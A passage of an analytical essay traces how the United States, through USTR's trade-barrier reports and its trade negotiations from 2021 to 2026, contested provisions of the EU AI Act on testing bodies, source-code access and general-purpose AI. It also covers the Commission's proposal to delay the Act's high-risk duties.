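The Trade and Technology Council, the obvious place to settle such differences, mostly avoided addressing the Act directly. The Council of the EU's *Trade and Technology Council WG1* (2024) contains a draft statement on AI for the forum's first meeting, in Pittsburgh in September 2021. In the draft, the US "notes with interest" the Commission's risk-based proposal, while the matching line about American measures is still a placeholder.

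The joint roadmap of December 2022 set up work on shared terms, on standards and risk-management tools, and on monitoring AI risks. In May 2023 the two sides published a list of 65 AI terms. Shared terms can help a company use the same documents in both markets, but the list did not address notified bodies or source code. The trade group CCIA wrote in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that the forum had been "a promising venue" as first conceived.

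In *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023), consumer organisations warned that officials could pre-empt the legislators by agreeing on the meaning of a word like "bias" before the Act was finished. A narrow definition might leave out kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. The organisations added that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret terms in EU legislation, and that most consumer groups had not taken part in the consultation on the roadmap.

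The consumer groups also disagreed with USTR about testing and source code. USTR complained that American laboratories could not certify high-risk systems, while the groups objected that most makers could certify their own, which they called a clear conflict of interest. They wanted outside assessment for all higher-risk systems, and access to source code for regulators, researchers and consumer advocates to help them detect unlawful conduct. They also opposed basing AI rules on World Trade Organization principles, because governments have often struggled to prove at the WTO that a measure is "necessary".

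European legislators did not accommodate the complaints about general-purpose AI either. The Parliament's June 2023 position added duties for developers of foundation models (large models that others build products on) and widened the bans on biometric identification.

### Testing bodies in the adopted law

The EU adopted the Act in spring 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689, and it entered into force on 1 August (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*). The Act kept its original basis in product-safety law (Kaminski and Selbst, *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, 2026).

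The rule on testing bodies changed little in the final law. A foreign body still needs an agreement between its country and the EU, but Article 39 now allows it to show "an equivalent level of compliance" if it does not meet the EU's requirements exactly.

Recital 127, which had no equivalent in the Commission's proposal, is the closest the Act comes to a concession. Under this recital, which refers to the EU's World Trade Organization commitments, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. USTR could fairly count this as a move toward its position, but a recital creates no right, and US laboratories still cannot issue certificates under the Act.

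### Source code in the adopted law

The US got more of what it wanted on source code. Article 74 kept the Council's conditions, which allow access only as a last resort. Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. The US government had asked in October 2022 for disclosed material to be returned or destroyed.

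The final law dropped the draft's provision giving notified bodies access to source code. Annex VII instead lets them examine the trained model and its parameters, the numerical values learned in training, once other reasonable means have failed. This may not reassure companies that build large models, since the parameters can be worth more than the code.

The law did not adopt the other American suggestions. It does not define when access is "necessary", and it gives the code's owner no special role in that decision. Article 92 also allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate the model. USTR had not discussed this power in 2023.

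American pressure may have contributed to the limits, but there are other explanations. The last-resort conditions already existed when the U.S. Government commented on them in October 2022, so that month's paper cannot have produced them, though the March 2022 feedback might have. The Commission's internal documents point to the EU's own trade commitments. The duty to delete data appeared in the Parliament's June 2023 text as part of a general rule to collect as little data as possible, an established principle of EU privacy law.

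The records of the Council of the European Union do not settle the matter either. Its presidency wrote that it had based the fourth compromise text, of October 2022, on member states' comments and bilateral contacts with them. The US government had sent its paper to some of those states, so an American request could have reached the Council as a member state's own.

A later text can also match a request that did not influence it. In October 2022 the Americans asked the EU to delete or define "digital sovereignty" in the article on standards. The Council of the EU (2022) had already replaced the phrase with "open strategic autonomy" in its third compromise text, dated September, explaining that ministers had approved the new term in April. The American officials had apparently worked from an earlier version.

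### Other laws, small companies and the wider requests

The final Act partly met USTR's request for clarity about other EU laws. Article 8 still lets makers of regulated products combine the Act's paperwork with what they already prepare. Article 10 lists conditions for using sensitive personal data to correct bias, including limits on access and a duty to delete the data afterwards. For much of the rest, Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on how the Act relates to other EU law. European companies had wanted the same clarity, so this change could have happened without American pressure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a proposal to simplify how the Act is implemented, suggests that the lack of clarity continued after the Act was adopted.

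Small companies kept their reduced assessment fees and gained lower fines and a simpler form for technical documentation. One benefit does depend on location. Article 62 gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes for testing new systems, only if they have a registered office or branch in the EU. An American start-up without one does not get this priority, which is a clearer case of unequal treatment than most of those USTR listed.

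The final law met the requests that USTR had left out of its report to varying degrees. Its definition of AI is close to the OECD's, and recital 12 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, much as the Americans had asked. Several EU governments and many European companies had wanted this too. Article 6 lets a provider show that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, which allows some individual assessment.

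The law separates the duties of general-purpose AI developers from those of the companies that use their models, as the U.S. Government had recommended. But it also requires every developer to document its models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, and adds safety duties for the most powerful models. The U.S. Government had asked for a lighter burden on general-purpose AI developers, and most of the leading ones were American.

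## How the AI Act left the report in 2024 and came back

The *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers*, which USTR published on 29 March 2024, omits most of the previous edition's material on the AI Act. Its EU chapter does not mention the Act under technical barriers to trade. The chapter's digital trade section covers only digital services taxes, which several European countries levy on large internet companies, and network usage fees, which European telecoms operators wanted those companies to pay.

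USTR kept only one of its 2023 complaints about the Act. Under intellectual property, on page 146, it again said that drafts did not protect disclosed source code well enough.

By then this was out of date. Parliament and the Council had agreed on a final text in December 2023, and Parliament approved it two weeks before USTR's report came out. That text made access to source code a last resort and required authorities to delete material they no longer needed. USTR still referred to "drafts", although it had updated the paragraph just above to say that the Data Act, an EU law on sharing data from connected devices, entered into force in January 2024. It probably carried the AI sentence over from 2023 without checking it against the final text.

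The sentence also fit poorly with USTR's October 2023 decision to withdraw support for proposed World Trade Organization rules that would have limited governments' power to demand source code. USTR wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. Its complaint about the AI Act concerned the narrower issue of protecting code after disclosure, but the US was no longer promoting the general principle behind that complaint.

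### Complaints that survived without the Act's name

USTR kept its broader criticism of European product testing, which covers much of what it had said about AI. On page 132 it still objected that testing bodies must be in the EU unless a mutual recognition agreement applies. It also complained that CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations, generally don't let people from outside the EU help draft standards, and don't give the few who take part a vote. This complaint also applies to the AI Act, because CEN and CENELEC are writing its harmonised standards.

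The shortage of notified bodies for medical devices also stayed in the report. USTR wrote that reviews were taking longer and that some companies still had difficulty getting one. An American maker of AI diagnostic software would have to wait for the same notified bodies.

The report no longer included the concern about smaller companies or the request to clarify how the Act fits with other EU laws. The final Act had met that request only in part.

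### The dispute over the deletions

In the press release for USTR (2024), Trade Representative Katherine Tai explained the cuts by saying the report had outgrown its statutory purpose and had come to list foreign measures even when they might be a legitimate use of government powers. Her examples were South Africa's efforts to make its economy more equitable after apartheid, import licences for narcotics and explosives, and restrictions on trade in endangered species. None of these involves digital rules, so the statement gives only a general reason for the AI Act cuts.

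The foreword to the 2024 edition likewise says that each trading partner has a "sovereign right" to adopt measures for legitimate public purposes, although a government might use such a purpose as a pretext.

Bill Reinsch, a trade expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, and several trade associations objected that the statute concerns a measure's effects on American trade, not its purpose. Consumer groups disagreed. In *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), the director of Public Citizen's trade programme described the 2024 edition as a positive step because it recognised that rules in the public interest are not necessarily trade barriers.

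The statute's wording supports the critics. Section 181 requires USTR to identify significant "barriers to, or distortions of" American exports, a phrase that also appears in USTR's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025). The section contains no exemption for measures with a good purpose. The 2024 foreword also kept the statement that a barrier need not break trade rules to be listed, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out valid regulation.

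USTR has discretion over what counts as "significant", and it notes every year that leaving a barrier out does not mean the US is unconcerned about it. It could have dropped most of the AI entry because the Act had not yet affected any sales. This reason would have been easier to defend than a test of purpose.

USTR also applied its principle unevenly. The 2024 edition still lists the EU's regulation against deforestation and Ireland's health warnings on alcohol. USTR said it supported the goals of the Irish rules and objected only to the procedure, but it could have said the same of the AI Act. Preventing unsafe AI systems is at least as plausible a legitimate public purpose as preventing deforestation.

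### The 2025 edition

President Trump's administration reversed the approach after taking office in January 2025. USTR published the new edition on 31 March, according to its list of press releases.

In *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025), NetChoice, an American trade association for internet companies, welcomed the AI Act's return to the report and the addition of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Public Citizen, which opposes such listings, agreed that the digital rules, including AI regulation, were back and called the result Big Tech's "hit list".

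NetChoice exaggerated how much had changed. It described the AI Act as a new entry, although USTR had mentioned the Act in every edition since 2022. It also wrote that the 2024 edition's digital-trade entry focused on content moderation and privacy law, but that entry covered taxes and network fees. NetChoice argued that the AI Act falls disproportionately on American firms because they lead in developing AI. This argument is better than USTR's in 2023, which left out general-purpose AI. But a European company with an equally capable model would have the same duties, so a heavier burden on the leading companies is not in itself discrimination by nationality.

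Two days later, on 2 April 2025, Trump held up a copy of the report while announcing tariffs on most of the world and called it a "special book" of other countries' trade barriers. This made being listed in it look more dangerous for a country than it had in 2023.

The connection to the tariff rates was weak, however, because USTR's published formula derived them from each country's goods trade deficit with the United States. Deleting the AI Act from the report would not have lowered the EU's rate. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose such tariffs (Shea, 2026, *EU trade deal may face new hurdle*).

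### The 2026 edition

Some of the comments USTR requested for the 2026 edition attacked the AI Act directly. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre generally sceptical of regulation, asked USTR to list the Act along with the DMA, the General Data Protection Regulation and others. ICLE claimed that each of these laws imposes, or is likely to impose, direct compliance costs of more than $100 million a year on major American technology firms. It applied the same threshold to laws already in force and to drafts on cybersecurity and space, so the figure is a poor guide to the AI Act's cost. It also doesn't show whether European competitors pay less.

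The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics and technology companies, wanted USTR to address measures on AI, among other barriers. In its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, Public Citizen opposed listing public-interest rules as trade barriers and called the report "a value judgment" about American priorities.

Public Citizen reports that companies and consumer groups did not have equal access to USTR. At least twice, it says, a USTR official asked an industry group for its communications with foreign regulators and assured the group that USTR was pressing the foreign government on its behalf. Officials also alerted technology groups to chances to comment. These contacts make it more plausible that industry influenced the report, but they do not show who wrote the AI Act entry.

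The 2026 edition appeared on 31 March. St. Louis reports that it lists the AI Act much as the 2025 edition did and adds AI policies from five other jurisdictions. Several of these have little to do with safety, such as Japan's subsidies for domestic AI capacity and government purchasing rules in Korea and Ecuador. USTR's interest in AI had thus widened from product rules to include government support for domestic AI industries, which is closer to the traditional subject of trade policy.

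The AI Act does not seem to have been the industry's main concern. In its comments, CCIA (2026) had identified 516 digital trade barriers in 61 countries. Its statement welcoming the 2026 edition highlighted digital taxes, platform regulation, data localisation, cloud restrictions, content quotas and payments to news publishers, but did not name the Act. In its own announcement, USTR (2026) quoted Trade Representative Jamieson Greer on the administration's new reciprocal trade agreements, under which other countries commit to remove barriers. The EU had only a framework for such an agreement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026).

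### Pressure on the AI Act and on other digital laws

The listing was part of a wider campaign. Ifri (2026), the French Institute of International Relations, describes a systematic effort by the Trump administration to deregulate technology in the United States and Europe. In the United States, the administration has dismantled frameworks for AI, cybersecurity and content moderation. It objects to similar rules for American companies at home, so its dislike of the AI Act can't be only about protecting exporters.

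Most of the specific threats concerned other laws. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum on foreign taxes, fines and regulations that target American companies. In it he told USTR to consider reviving section 301 investigations of digital services taxes. The White House said the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content, would face scrutiny.

The clearest American step against the AI Act itself came in April 2025, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission published the final code in July, and several leading American developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused.

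During the trade negotiations that summer, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Politico that the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA were "not part of trade negotiations from our side", according to the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*. The US and the EU reached a deal in July 2025 but then disagreed about how to describe digital rules in the joint statement. Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025) named the DSA as the law on which Washington wanted to keep concessions possible.

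The joint statement of 21 August 2025 did not mention the AI Act. The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". They also committed to making conformity assessments easier in more industrial sectors. That promise comes closest to USTR's 2023 complaint about testing bodies, and an agreement that covered AI would let American laboratories certify high-risk systems. But the statement did not list AI among those sectors.

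Relations worsened in December 2025, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA. Bloomberg's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) reported Greer as saying the July deal contained language against discrimination towards American digital companies. A few days later USTR threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" if the EU continued to restrict American service providers, according to Xinhua's *US threatens to retaliate against EU tech regulation* (2025). USTR named European companies that could suffer in return, including the French AI developer Mistral. The dispute was about the EU's treatment of service providers in general, and AI was involved mainly as a possible target for retaliation.

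In 2026 the DMA became the main subject. Greer said in April that the US was holding talks with the Commission on the DMA "for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF, a Washington think tank affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation, proposed a section 301 investigation of the DMA if the talks failed. In May, the EU provisionally agreed to remove duties on American goods, and USTR replied that the EU must also address non-tariff barriers and regulatory matters, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). Trump separately threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

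The pressure peaked in July, when American lawmakers urged Trump to open a section 301 investigation of the DMA and the DSA, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026). On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers, Feng (2026) reported in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The next day Trump announced that the US would investigate the EU under section 301. His complaint was about the fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Neither the lawmakers' request nor Trump's complaint was about the AI Act.

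USTR opened a section 301 investigation in March 2026 that includes the EU, but it concerns excess manufacturing capacity. In November, USTR (2026) determined that the practices of 14 economies in this area were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. That finding gives the US no legal basis to retaliate against rules on AI, although tariffs imposed for one reason can still be useful in bargaining about another.

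### The proposal to delay the high-risk duties

The EU meanwhile began to reconsider the Act's timetable. Under the original schedule, most of its provisions were to apply from 2 August 2026, as Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Coming to the EU* (2024) explained to American companies. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were to apply a year later.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of its digital simplification package, the Digital Omnibus. The duties for the uses in Annex III would apply six months after standards and other compliance tools were ready, and those for products a year after. If the tools were not ready, the duties would apply anyway from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products. The change needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council.

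Some observers see American pressure behind the change. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, wrote that Brussels was "stepping back on tech regulation, under intense pressure from the U.S." *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* traces proposals in the package to requests from large technology companies and argues that the Trump administration helped them. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinationals. That sum covers all EU technology rules, though, and a match between a request and a proposal does not show that one caused the other.

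In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also publicly asked the Commission for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

The official reason was that the standards were late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to finish them by April 2025, but the work ran into 2026. The missing standards made compliance harder for everyone selling high-risk systems in the EU, wherever they were based.

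The timing is consistent with the American explanation. In early July 2025 the Commission ruled out a pause, although it already knew that the standards were late. By November it had changed its mind. The trade deal and the joint statement came in between, but so did Draghi's speech, and the standards were still unfinished with the deadline only nine months away.

The content of the proposal fits the standards explanation better. It tied the new dates to the standards, and it postponed duties that fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as on American software companies. The Commission did not propose to suspend the general-purpose AI duties, which the US Mission had objected to and which had applied since August 2025. Another part of the proposal would have given American developers with generative AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output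 as artificial in a machine-readable way, but the French developer Mistral would have gained the same extra time.
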